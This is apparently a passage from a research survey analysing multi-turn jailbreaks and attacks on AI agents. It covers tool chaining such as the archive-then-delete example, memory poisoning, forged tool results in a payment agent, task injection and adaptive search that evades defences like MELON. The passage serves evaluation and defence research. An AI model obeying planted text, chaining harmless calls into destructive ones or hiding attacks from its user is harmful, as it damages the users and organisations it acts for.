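*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) also reports mixed results across three tasks and five target models. Multi-turn search beat single-turn search only for some tasks and models. But the later turns always uncovered some new failures, so a multi-turn test could be worth running even where its overall success rate was no higher.

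Deleting the target's memory tests the effect of conversation more directly. An ablation in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) removed the dialogue history, so Llama-3-8B received each query separately. This lowered the failure rate by 25.5%, more than removing any other part of the attack did. The drop probably overstates the advantage over a good single-turn attack, because messages written for a conversation often make little sense alone, and an attacker who knew the target had no memory would write different ones.

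*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn versions of the same harmful goals. Its benchmark contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 goals. The single-turn versions came from a different attack generator, ADV-LLM. The multi-turn versions succeeded more often, and the gap widened with the number of turns. In the five categories with the lowest single-turn attack success rates, six-turn conversations raised the rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

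A six-turn conversation uses six queries, and repetition can produce a gain of that size. If a single-turn attack had a 15% chance on every goal in a category, six attempts would reach 62%, a gain of 47 points. The selection was also uneven, because Song and colleagues kept conversations that had already succeeded against several models and picked out categories where the single-turn attack had done worst. Every message was written in advance, so the attacker could not adapt to the replies. If the conversations still did better than six single-turn attempts, feedback during the attack could not explain the advantage.

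Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, measured the effects of extra turns and extra conversations separately, using a 4-billion-parameter attacker they had trained. One test raised the limit on a single conversation from one turn to five, and the other raised the number of five-turn conversations from one to five. The attack success rate generally rose in both tests, and extra conversations helped most on the harder models that the attacker had not trained against.

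The two curves don't compare equal budgets. Going from one turn to five adds up to four queries, while going from one five-turn conversation to five adds up to twenty. With five queries, the right comparison would be one five-turn conversation against five one-turn conversations, but Park and colleagues didn't plot results for five one-turn conversations.

Their other results suggest that many goals needed little conversation. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the model used in training, successful attacks took an average of 1.43 turns, so at least 57% of them succeeded on the first turn. Using three conversations instead of one raised the ASR on that model from 87.8% to 96.8%.

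Preparing for later turns seems to have helped against Llama-3.1-8B. With three conversations, Park and colleagues' attacker had a success rate of 90.6% when each message was rewarded only for its immediate result, and 97.3% when messages also earned credit for later success. The order reversed on HarmBench against gpt-oss-20b, which the attacker had not trained against. There, the attacker rewarded only for immediate results succeeded 27.0% of the time, compared with 16.5% for the other. Skill at setting up later turns may not carry over to a model that refuses differently.

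### What the attacker remembers

An attacker can keep a record of failed attempts that are no longer in the target's context. In *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker backtracks whenever an exchange fails to raise the judge's risk score, but keeps a short note of what it tried and why that failed.

Every attack in the study had at most twenty queries per run, including any exchanges it later deleted. On HarmBench, the new attack achieved 24.4% of goals against GPT-4o in one run, while the best rival achieved 15.6% in five runs, using up to 100 queries. The difference therefore can't be due to more tries, and Novikova and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the attacker's memory of rejected exchanges. The target models, including GPT-4o, date from 2024 and have successors, but the finding is more about the attacker's method than the targets.

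All the rival attacks were also multi-turn, so the study shows that the attacker's memory helps but not that the target's memory is needed. An attacker could keep the same notes while opening a new conversation for each query.

### How much of the conversation is needed afterwards

He et al. tested the value of the earlier conversation by deleting one exchange at a time from successful attacks, keeping the attacker's last message unchanged and generating a new final reply. The attack still succeeded after 52.9% of the deletions.

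Neither figure directly measures the share of turns that matter. A new reply can be harmless by chance even with nothing deleted, which would make some turns look essential when they aren't. Two turns can also serve the same purpose, so deleting either one has no effect but deleting both would stop the attack.

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, removed whole stretches from the beginning instead. They sent only the last k attacker messages in a new conversation and let the target write new replies. The "effective horizon" is the smallest k that recovers the original score:

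$$H_{\text{eff}}=\min\{k:\tilde v_k\geq v-\epsilon\}.$$

Here v is the judge's score for the original attack, $\tilde v_k$ is the score after replaying the last k messages, and ε is a small allowed drop in score. In one five-turn attack that scored the maximum of 5, replaying only the last message scored 4 and replaying the last two scored 5. The effective horizon was therefore two turns, or 40% of the conversation.

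The team applied this to successful attacks by XTeaming and by TROJail, a trained attacker. In conversations of three to five turns, the effective horizon averaged 50% to 60% of the conversation's length. In a larger test with XTeaming, it averaged 51% across 111 successful five-turn attacks, or about two and a half messages. More than half of the successful two-turn attacks worked with the last message alone.

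These averages are probably somewhat low. Each replay gets a new random reply, and the method stops at the shortest replay that succeeds, so a lucky success with one message counts even if that message would usually fail. Wei and colleagues recommend repeated replays as a more robust test.

The results support part of each view. When the last message also works in a new conversation, the target didn't need the earlier turns, and an attacker who had guessed that message at the start could have succeeded in one turn. But most of the longer attacks needed more than one message, and the attacker may also have needed the removed turns to find out what to ask, as Wei and colleagues stress.

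Their training experiment supports the same conclusion. TROJail normally gives every message equal credit for the final success. Reducing the credit for messages before the effective horizon improved the trained attacker on all nine combinations of target and benchmark, by 6.9 points on average. Giving those messages no credit made it worse on four of the nine. The attacker apparently learned something from the early messages, even though the finished attack could succeed without them.

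### Continuing, trimming or starting again

Earlier conversation history can also make an attack less likely to succeed. Wei and colleagues took XTeaming attacks that had failed after five turns and gave them up to five more. One version continued from the full conversation, while another went back to the highest-scoring point and kept only the recent messages needed to recover that score. They did not test a fresh five-turn attempt, but their figures put an upper limit on what it could have gained.

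If a first attempt achieves a share μ of the goals, the average gain from a second independent attempt of the same kind is at most μ(1 − μ), and equals it when all goals are equally hard. The last column of the table gives this limit. All figures except the initial ASR are in percentage points.

| Target | ASR after five turns | Gain with full history | Gain with trimmed history | Limit for a fresh attempt |
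|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.9% | 13.2 | 22.6 | 21.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 10.1 | 15.1 | 15.7 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1% | 3.1 | 10.7 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 10.1 | 18.9 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 8.2 | 20.1 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 8.2 | 17.0 | 24.9 |
| Average | | 8.8 | 17.4 | 17.5 |

Continuing with the full history gained only half of the most a fresh attempt could have gained. Trimming the history raised the average gain almost exactly to that limit. Because goals differ in difficulty, a real fresh attempt would have gained less than the limit, so trimming probably beat starting again. The evidence is clearest for GPT-5.6 Luna, where the trimmed conversation reached about 13 more goals out of 159 than the limit.

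Attacks averaged 16 to 17 queries per goal both with and without trimming. With ActorBreaker, trimming also gained more on average than the limit (19.2 points against 15.6), but it used 40% more queries than simply continuing.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A controlled test would give one attacker model the same goals, the same judge and twenty queries per goal in four conditions.

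| Condition | Target remembers earlier messages | Attacker sees earlier replies |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh tries without feedback | No | No |
| Fresh tries with feedback | No | Yes |
| Scripted conversations | Yes | No |
| Adaptive conversations | Yes | Yes |

The difference in attack success between fresh tries with and without feedback would measure what the attacker gains by learning from refusals. The difference between scripted conversations and fresh tries without feedback would measure the effect of the target's memory. Comparing adaptive conversations with fresh tries that get feedback would show whether that memory still helps an attacker who can learn from refusals in both cases. Yang and colleagues and their critics disagree about this last point.

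Plotting the attack success rate after every query, from the first to the twentieth, would show how the number of tries affects success in each condition. The conversations should vary in length, such as two, five, ten and twenty turns, since a single badly chosen length could hide a real advantage.

The judge would have to score every reply in all four conditions, because scoring only the last reply of a conversation would give fresh tries more chances to succeed. Deleted exchanges would still count as queries. The attacker would also need separate instructions for each condition, all refined with equal effort. Otherwise the test would repeat the mistake of sending messages written for a conversation to a target that no longer has the earlier exchanges in its context.

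The test would need more data than most of the studies above collected. With 159 goals, one run per condition and success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two conditions is about 11 percentage points if they are treated as independent samples. Using the same goals in every condition and running each goal several times per condition would reduce it. The repeated runs would also let researchers estimate each goal's chance of success on each turn, which an attacker needs in order to decide when to abandon a conversation and start a new one.

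## How attacks on tool-using agents build up over many steps

Earlier turns in a chat can help an attacker only by adding text to the conversation, but an agent's earlier steps can also change files, accounts and stored notes. Those changes remain after the conversation ends. An attacker can therefore divide the harm among several actions, plant hostile text in several places the agent will visit, or store an instruction that takes effect in a later session. Attacks on agents are also judged by their effects, such as a money transfer or a deleted file, rather than by what the agent wrote.

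### Five kinds of long attack

Jiang and colleagues built *AgentLAB* (February 2026) to measure such attacks. It has 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments, including a bank, an office mailbox and a web shop. Each case uses one of five attacks, with a cap on the number of turns:

- In intent hijacking (7 turns), a malicious user talks the agent into the whole forbidden task, for example by posing as an auditor.
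- In tool chaining (20 turns), the user asks for a series of harmless-looking actions that add up to the forbidden task.
- In objective drifting (15 turns), text planted on web pages gradually changes what the agent is trying to achieve, such as buying a premium shirt instead of the cheapest one.
- In task injection (5 turns), planted texts lead the agent from the user's task to the attacker's through a plausible step in between, such as searching the inbox.
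- In memory poisoning (12 turns), planted text enters the agent's long-term memory as a supposed user preference, and later makes a harmful request look normal.

The table gives the share of cases in which each attack succeeded.

| Model | Intent hijacking | Tool chaining | Objective drifting | Task injection | Memory poisoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78% | 96% | 92% | 93% | 48% | 82% |
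| GPT-4o | 74% | 94% | 79% | 80% | 63% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1 | 53% | 90% | 67% | 87% | 35% | 66% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60% | 95% | 74% | 22% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 | 46% | 96% | 16% | 43% | 67% | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 | 27% | 73% | 5% | 0% | 39% | 29% |

The paper gives GPT-5.1 an overall rate of 69.9%, but the five rates it reports for that model average 60.2%. No task injection succeeded against Claude 4.5, but tool chaining did in 73% of cases, so the model's 29% average is a poor guide to either attack. All six models now have successors.

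Attack success rose with the number of turns allowed. Task injection against GPT-4o reached about 80% at five turns, and against Qwen-3 it levelled off near 90% by the third. More steps to optimise the attack text also raised success, but by less, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that turns matter more. This comparison is rough, because a turn and an optimisation step take different amounts of resources. The curve for turns also starts at zero turns, where there is no attack, so its initial rise is bound to be steep.

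It is also unclear what a turn means for task injection. In the published algorithm, the attacker plants its texts, runs the agent and writes new texts if the attack fails, for up to five rounds, which matches the five-turn cap. Each round is a new attempt, so if a turn is a round, part of the rise in attack success comes from retrying.

Jiang and colleagues also tried a standard one-shot injection, which tells the agent to put the attacker's task first. It succeeded in 62.5% of cases on GPT-4o, compared with 79.9% for task injection. The one-shot and task injection rates were 2.1% and 21.5% on GPT-5.1, 41.0% and 43.1% on Gemini 3, and zero for both on Claude 4.5. Retries alone can't explain the gap on GPT-5.1, since five independent attempts with the one-shot text would succeed in at most 10% of cases. But the longer attack also used text written for each case by an attacker who could see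 the agent's tool calls and reasoning.

A tester can't list every place where hostile text might enter a long task. *AgentDoG2* (2026) points out that an agent given the same task twice may take different steps and produce different files, so these entry points change during the run.

### Chains of harmless calls

Tool chaining was the most successful attack on every model in *AgentLAB*. The method comes from *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), which gives the example of a user who wants to destroy an important document. The user makes three requests that are each ordinary on their own: compress the document into an archive, delete the original as a duplicate, and clear out old archives, which destroys the only remaining copy.

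Three models build such attacks automatically. The first plans a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last does harm. The second runs the chain in a simulated environment and repairs any calls that fail. The third writes an innocent request for each early call. The agent under test receives these early steps as a finished history instead of carrying them out, and the attacker then has up to three live turns to get the agent to make the last call. Much of the conversation is therefore invented, as in the long prompts described earlier. Li, He and colleagues argue that a real attacker could supply such a history through a hijacked account or through software that accepts old message logs.

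Across 483 cases and eight agents, the attack succeeded in 80.0% of cases by the first live turn, 88.9% by the second and 91.2% by the third. The second turn succeeded in about 45% of the cases where the first had failed, and the third in about 21% of those that remained. In a small pilot with up to ten turns, the success rate rose almost not at all after the third. The agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, which newer ones have replaced. GPT-4.1 both planned the attacks and judged whether they succeeded, and the team left human checks of its verdicts to later work.

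On 390 of the cases, the full attack succeeded 95.1% of the time and a single request with the same final goal succeeded 72.8% of the time, so most cases didn't need a chain. Li, He and colleagues attribute the 22-point difference to the harmless-looking history, but the full attack also had up to three tries at the last step, while the single request had one. In the main test, the second and third tries added 11 points to the success rate. *AgentLAB* has no single-request baseline for tool chaining, so the chain may also contribute less to its high success rates than it appears to.

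The attacker in these tests knew every tool, file and account in the environment. Li, He and colleagues then moved to real tool servers and showed the attacker only the tool descriptions. With a prepared chain, the attacker's success rate against GPT-4.1 on 32 tasks was 35.5%, which is far below 95% but well above the 12.5% for an attacker who improvised.

*Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares the same harmful tasks given as single requests and as conversations. The 365 tasks involve files, databases, a terminal, a web browser and the note-taking app Notion. A model rewrote each one as a conversation of two to seven turns, 3.19 on average, with the same outcome. Some rewrites disguise the harmful request, for example by giving a destructive command a harmless name in one turn and running it under that name in another. The rest break the task into smaller steps. The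 table shows the share of tasks that the agent completed.

| Model | Single turn | Several turns | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.7% | 71.8% | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 55.1% | 78.1% | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 39.7% | 14.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.5% | 78.9% | 13.4 |
| Seed-1.6 | 63.3% | 73.2% | 9.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76.2% | 84.9% | 8.8 |
| Average | 55.0% | 71.1% | 16.1 |

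DeepSeek-V3.2 had little protection to lose, since it refused only 7% of the single requests. Claude's refusals fell from 44% to 15%.

If all the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, sending Claude the single request three times would have reached an 83% success rate, higher than the conversations did. Real repeats would probably have raised the success rate much less, because the team ran Claude at temperature zero, where its responses to the same request vary little.

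Longer conversations made Claude even more vulnerable. On a set of 70 tasks, splitting the work into up to ten turns raised the attack success rate from 14.3% to 58.6%. Inserting unrelated chores between the original turns also raised it, but by a smaller amount. Finer splitting can't explain this second increase, because the harmful steps stayed the same. Perhaps the agent is less able to connect the steps when other work separates them.

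*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) reports a similar advantage for attackers who ask for an illegal task step by step and adapt to the replies. Agents completed substantially more under these attacks than under single prompts, and more than under chat attacks adapted to agents. The study analyses the time until the first success, which is similar to analysing the per-turn chance $h_t$ used above for chat.

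A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that an agent is safe. Li, Yu and colleagues looked at 302 runs in which the agent neither refused nor finished the task, and 74% ended in technical errors. A more capable model that was equally willing to help would have done more harm.

### Memory that carries an attack into later sessions

An agent with long-term memory saves notes after each session and looks some of them up before the next. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of memory poisoning, describes this with two equations:

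$$M_t=U(M_{t-1},\tau_t),\qquad c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},x_t).$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the record of session t, including everything the agent read, and U is the procedure that updates the memory M. When a new request $x_t$ arrives, ρ selects the notes $c_t$ the agent will see. The attacker controls only a piece of text in one session's record. If U saves that text, ρ can select it weeks later with no further work by the attacker.

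A planted note has to pass three stages. The agent must save it, a later request must call it up, and the agent must act on it. If w, r and u are the chances of passing each stage, given that the note passed the one before, the attack succeeds with probability

$$P=w\,r\,u.$$

The first stage, getting the agent to save the planted note, can be easy. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the note in 24 of 25 tests on their public interfaces, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 22. The second stage, retrieving the note, depends on what the user asks next. In tests of agent actions, the memory system retrieved the note for 94% to 98% of requests close to the attacker's goal, but for only 13% to 18% of distant ones. Over all three stages, attacks on agent actions succeeded 3% to 66% of the time for close requests, depending on the model, and 0% to 5% of the time for distant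 ones.

These rates are per request, and an injected note stored in memory can affect any later request, so one injection can amount to many attempts. If a note has a 2% chance of affecting each unrelated request, and the chances are independent, it has a 64% chance of affecting at least one of 50 requests. The true figure could be much lower, because one user's requests tend to resemble each other, and a note that is irrelevant to one may be irrelevant to all.

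The design of an agent's memory also affects how vulnerable it is. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten undefended agents and found that planted notes corrupted their behaviour in 55% to 67% of cases. Notes that arrived through tool results or other agents did more damage than notes in the user's own messages. Memories that kept whole passages were the most vulnerable, while breaking text into separate facts weakened the attack.

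*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared the agents HERMES and OpenClaw and found HERMES much easier to poison. HERMES writes to memory more freely, and it copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a planted note comes back even when the user's request is unrelated to it.

Some early figures for memory poisoning were higher. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) says that one attack's inventors reported planting a memory more than 95% of the time and succeeding more than 70% of the time on most datasets, but tested it largely in idealised settings.

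### How single-turn defences fared

Jiang and colleagues tried four defences designed for one-shot attacks, and the results varied widely. A safety reminder in the system prompt cut the success rate of intent hijacking on Claude 4.5 from 27.2% to 6.9%, but that of tool chaining only from 73.3% to 57.9%. The Llama Guard classifier reduced intent hijacking on GPT-4o only from 74.0% to 71.0%. Repeating the user's request at every step slightly raised the success rate of task injection on Qwen-3, to 95.1%.

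The fourth defence, a classifier that looks for instructions in tool results, cut the success rate of task injection on Qwen-3 from 93.1% to 6.9%, but cut that of memory poisoning only from 48.0% to 41.2%. A defence that checks one text at a time can evidently stop a long attack if each planted text still looks like an instruction, but it is less effective against text that looks like an ordinary preference.

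Defences that consider the whole run did better in the tests of Li, Yu and colleagues. On 100 multi-turn tasks, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 88% of the time without a defence and 85% with LlamaFirewall, which screens prompts and actions. A second model that checked the agent's whole course of action against a safety policy reduced this to 16%. (The 100 tasks were easier to attack than the full set, where the undefended rate was 72%.)

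The team's own defence, ToolShield, brought the rate to 15%. It has the agent first try each new tool in a sandbox and write itself notes about what could go wrong. Using both defences lowered the rate to 7%. ToolShield didn't make Claude refuse any of 170 harmless tasks. But it helped weaker models less, and Gemini 3 Flash still completed 60% of the harmful tasks on the full set.

Li, He and colleagues found that extra turns can reverse the ranking of two defences. They compared ToolShield with a prompt telling GPT-4.1 to weigh harms and benefits over the whole conversation before each tool call.

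| Defence | Success by first live turn | By second | By third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| Harm-benefit prompt | 58.6% | 80.5% | 86.7% |
| ToolShield | 68.5% | 75.6% | 78.1% |

After one turn, the harm-benefit prompt appears to reduce attack success by 29 points, more than ToolShield does. After three turns, it reduces attack success by only 7 points, and ToolShield is the better defence.

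Attackers who knew the exact text of a defence prompt did 7 to 10 points worse by the third turn than attackers who didn't. They stopped taking natural-looking next steps and tried to argue their way around the defence, which gave the agent new reasons to refuse. This shows that the attacker model used its knowledge badly, and a better attacker could have ignored what it knew.

*ROPE* (2026) describes a defence that tracks where data came from and blocks a harmful tool call if a value in it comes from content an attacker could have written. *AgentLAB*'s task injection never succeeded against this defence on any of three models. Another defence, MELON, held the attack's success rate to 0.4% or less, but agents using it completed only 14% to 27% of their users' tasks while under attack. Checking the origin of a value works the same way however many steps the attacker uses. It would presumably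 do little against a malicious user, though, because the harmful values would then come from the person the agent is supposed to obey.

### A replay in which one technique made the difference

Researchers or their models wrote the attacks in all of these benchmarks. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) instead used 4,371 attacks from a public contest in which people tried to make a bank's payment agent break its rules. Uchibeke replayed them in a simulated bank on 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. One version of each replay sent only the attacker's last message, and the other sent all of them in order. An attack succeeded if a payment went to a recipient the bank's policy didn't allow.

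The table covers the three policy levels that allowed some recipients and forbade others. Each figure is a number of replays, where a replay is one attack on one model.

| Kind of attack | Last message only | All messages |
|---|---|---|
| Fake structured data (JSON injection) | 1 of 2,184 | 112 of 2,183 |
| Claims of authority | 5 of 18,885 | 13 of 17,666 |
| Direct requests for a transfer | 1 of 13,188 | 3 of 12,730 |
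| All others | 3 of 5,067 | 2 of 4,939 |
| Total | 10 of 39,324 | 130 of 37,518 |

Overall, sending the whole conversation raised the success rate from 0.025% to 0.35%, about fourteenfold. Without JSON injection, the rate roughly doubled, from 0.024% to 0.051%. There were only 27 successes in all, so that increase could be due to chance.

Nearly all of the 112 successes came from 103 attacks in which the attacker's message contained a forged result from the bank's recipient-checking tool. The agent then acted as if the check had already happened. People wrote these attacks in just eight sessions, and the attacks worked on seven of the 14 models.

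An average success rate is a weighted sum over the kinds of attack in the test:

$$\text{ASR}=\sum_f w_f\,\text{ASR}_f,$$

where $w_f$ is the share of replays that use attack family f. JSON injection made up 6% of the multi-turn replays and 86% of the successes. If it had made up half of the replays, the average would have been about 2.6%, and without it the average would have been 0.05%, on the same models. Averages in the other benchmarks depend on their mixtures too. *AgentLAB* gives each of its five attacks equal weight, which no real attacker has any reason to do.

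Large counts can also make an average look more certain than it is. Of the 140 successes in both versions, 67 came from a single session, and only 24 of 790 sessions produced any. Uchibeke calculates margins of error by session because replaying one person's idea on 14 models doesn't amount to 14 independent discoveries.

The replays probably understate what a live attacker could do over several turns, as replayed Crescendo messages did. Uchibeke counts 532 single-message replays of the forged-result group but 1,441 full-conversation replays, presumably because the forged result was often in an earlier message that the shorter replay left out. For those attacks, the full conversation added the forged result itself as well as more context.

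A forbidden payment also differs from a tool chain because it is visible in one tool call, where the recipient isn't on the approved list. When a simple program checked each payment against the policy before it went through, none of 69,297 replays succeeded. Uchibeke's company develops this check, but the result is unsurprising because the program ignores the conversation. The same kind of check would not stop the archive attack in *STAC* if the user is allowed to compress and delete files, because no single call breaks a rule.

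Measuring success by executed payments also avoided a large judging error. Uchibeke had two language models judge the transcripts as well, and one missed 36% of the confirmed forbidden payments.

### When a planted trigger loses force

A longer task can also work against the attacker. In *SEAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a malicious tool whose description included an instruction to use it whenever a certain piece of corrupted text appeared. They placed that text in one tool result during a 20-round task, with 20 runs for each position from round 2 to round 20.

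Qwen-2.5-7B ignored the trigger from the start. Qwen-2.5-72B sometimes called the malicious tool when the trigger came early, but it soon almost stopped doing so as the trigger came later. Zhou and colleagues think that, as the context grows, the agent fails to consider the planted condition in its reasoning. The decline isn't universal, since the same simple trigger worked on Llama-3.1-8B at 40% to 100% of the positions tested in seven other tasks of six to ten rounds. All three models date from 2024 and have newer successors.

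These results are consistent with the rising curves in *AgentLAB*. Zhou and colleagues measured the chance of success at one particular round, with one trigger per run, while *AgentLAB* counts a success at any point within the limit. An attacker who could plant the trigger in every round would have 19 chances in a 20-round task, so the chance of at least one success could keep rising even as each new trigger became less likely to work.

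## How adaptive search raises success against agents

An attacker whose planted text fails can plant it again in case another run succeeds, or rewrite it based on how it failed. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of both approaches from January 2025, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The target was an agent running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, which Anthropic has since replaced. The scenarios came from AgentDojo, with some added by the agency.

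Repeating the attacks raised their success rate moderately. Across five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script, the average rose from 57% with a single attempt to 80% with 25 attempts. If every case had had a 57% chance per attempt, 25 attempts would almost always have worked, so the attack texts used must have had almost no chance of working in roughly a fifth of the cases.

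Rewriting the attacks raised success more. Red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) from the agency and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this particular model. They practised on some of the user tasks in one simulated environment and tested on others. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments. The two experiments used different sets of malicious tasks, so their gains aren't directly comparable, and the 81% figure doesn't account for however many queries the red-teamers used while practising.

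### The search loop

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that nearly all successful adaptive attacks share one loop:

1. Propose one or more candidate attack texts.
2. Test each on the target and score the result.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Update the method or the pool of candidates, and propose again.

A person experimenting in a chat window, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, and an evolutionary search all follow this loop. In the team's own search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro read a selection of earlier attempts and the target's responses to them, then wrote eight candidates at a time. A second model rated each result from 1 to 10, and a database kept candidates that were both strong and different from one another.

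The rating matters because, while every attempt is failing, a record of only success or failure can't guide the search, which becomes random. A partial score can show that an agent that considered the attacker's request and then declined came closer to complying than one that ignored it.

The attacker remembers earlier queries, so the queries are not independent. The chance that the next one succeeds can rise as the attacker learns from failures, and these chances combine over a search in the same way as the per-turn chances $h_t$ over a conversation. If each query has a constant 1% chance, at least one of 50 succeeds 39% of the time. If the chance starts at 1% and rises by 0.2 percentage points after each failure, at least one succeeds 95% of the time.

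The order of attempts matters in an adaptive search, so averaging over all possible orders no longer works for a tester. Forecasts that assume independent attempts may be too low. A search of 800 queries is also only one observation, and it might have gone differently with another first guess. Nasr and colleagues ran one search per scenario and report high variance between runs.

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how much an attacker gains from seeing the results of its earlier attempts. One attacker model tried to make a GPT-5-series model break an instruction from its developer. It had the same number of queries in two conditions. Either every query was an independent try, or the attacker saw each result before writing the next attack. Attacks in sequence succeeded on more of the test cases, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.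 OpenAI published the result only as a curve. The experiment is one half of the controlled comparison proposed earlier for conversations, and it shows that feedback helps at an equal query count, even when the target keeps no memory of earlier attempts.

### Defences that had faced only fixed attacks

Nasr and colleagues turned these methods on twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The defences were of four kinds:

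- Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks off trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an optimised protective instruction.
- Three retrain the model on known attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign).
- Four are separate filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor).
- Two rely on a hidden check. Data Sentinel tests whether the incoming text stops a model from repeating a secret key. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls.

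Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses tested. Against MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attack to 96% with adaptive attacks. Circuit Breakers failed on every HarmBench goal. The researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand because their trained attacker sometimes learned to raise its score without achieving anything.

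The table gives results for 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 queries each. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard text. It never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so the table omits those results. The medians cover only scenarios in which the search succeeded.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini, search | Median queries |
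|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

The most instructive result is for GPT-5 Mini without any defence. It would have scored perfectly in a test with the standard attack text, but adaptive search succeeded in three quarters of the scenarios. Both models now have successors, but anyone who tests a new model with an old attack could overestimate its security in the same way.

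The medians for Gemini 2.5 Pro are very small. The search generated eight candidates per round, so a median of 13 falls in the second round. Much of the gain over the fixed text must therefore have come from having a capable model write an attack for the particular scenario, with little searching. Feedback probably mattered more against GPT-5 Mini, where the medians range from 38 to 110. Most searches levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, and Nasr and colleagues suspect that extra queries would help more in parallel searches than in longer ones.

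MELON had almost completely stopped *AgentLAB*'s task injection, but that attack did not account for how MELON works. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacker model was not told about the defence and in 95% when it was given a full description. With that description, the attacker wrote texts that took effect in the real run but not in MELON's second, checking run.

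The prompt-based defences offered no improvement over an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Spotlighting lowered the search's success against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a gap that chance alone is unlikely to produce over 80 scenarios. The team's conclusion that these defences offer no improvement therefore seems too broad. PIGuard resisted the search better than the other filters, but with it switched on, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its users' tasks, down from 74%.

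The team left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because the attack is bound to fail against them in most of these scenarios. Such defences work for only a limited range of tasks, so the twelve failures don't show how well these defences would perform.

### What human attackers find

People are adaptive attackers too, and the security company Gray Swan has run two large public competitions in which they attacked AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent red-teaming challenge of March and April 2025, in which participants could attack in conversation or by planting text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition from late 2025 that was limited to planted text. In nearly every scenario of that second competition,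 a successful attack also required the agent to hide the attack from its user.

| | 2025 challenge | Indirect injection arena |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attempts per success | 29 | 31 |
| Success rate per attempt, by model | 1.5% to 6.7% | 0.5% to 8.5% |

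*Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, from The Decoder, gives the range of attack success rates for the 2025 challenge and reports that Claude models had the lowest. Every model in the challenge eventually failed in every scenario.

In the arena, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of attempts, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. The rate was 4.8% for Kimi K2 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers therefore needed about 200 attempts per success against Opus and 12 against Gemini. Counted by scenario, participants broke Opus in 13 of 37 (35%) and Gemini in all 37. The final results exclude four trial scenarios. The organisers had asked vendors to switch off outside filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning.

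Attempts per success does not measure how many attempts a newcomer needs to succeed for the first time. Participants who found a working attack reused it, and the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. Attempts that nobody submitted for judging also counted as failures. The medians from Nasr and colleagues' automated search, 13 to 110 queries for the two models in the table, come closer to measuring first success, although they exclude scenarios in which no attack succeeded.

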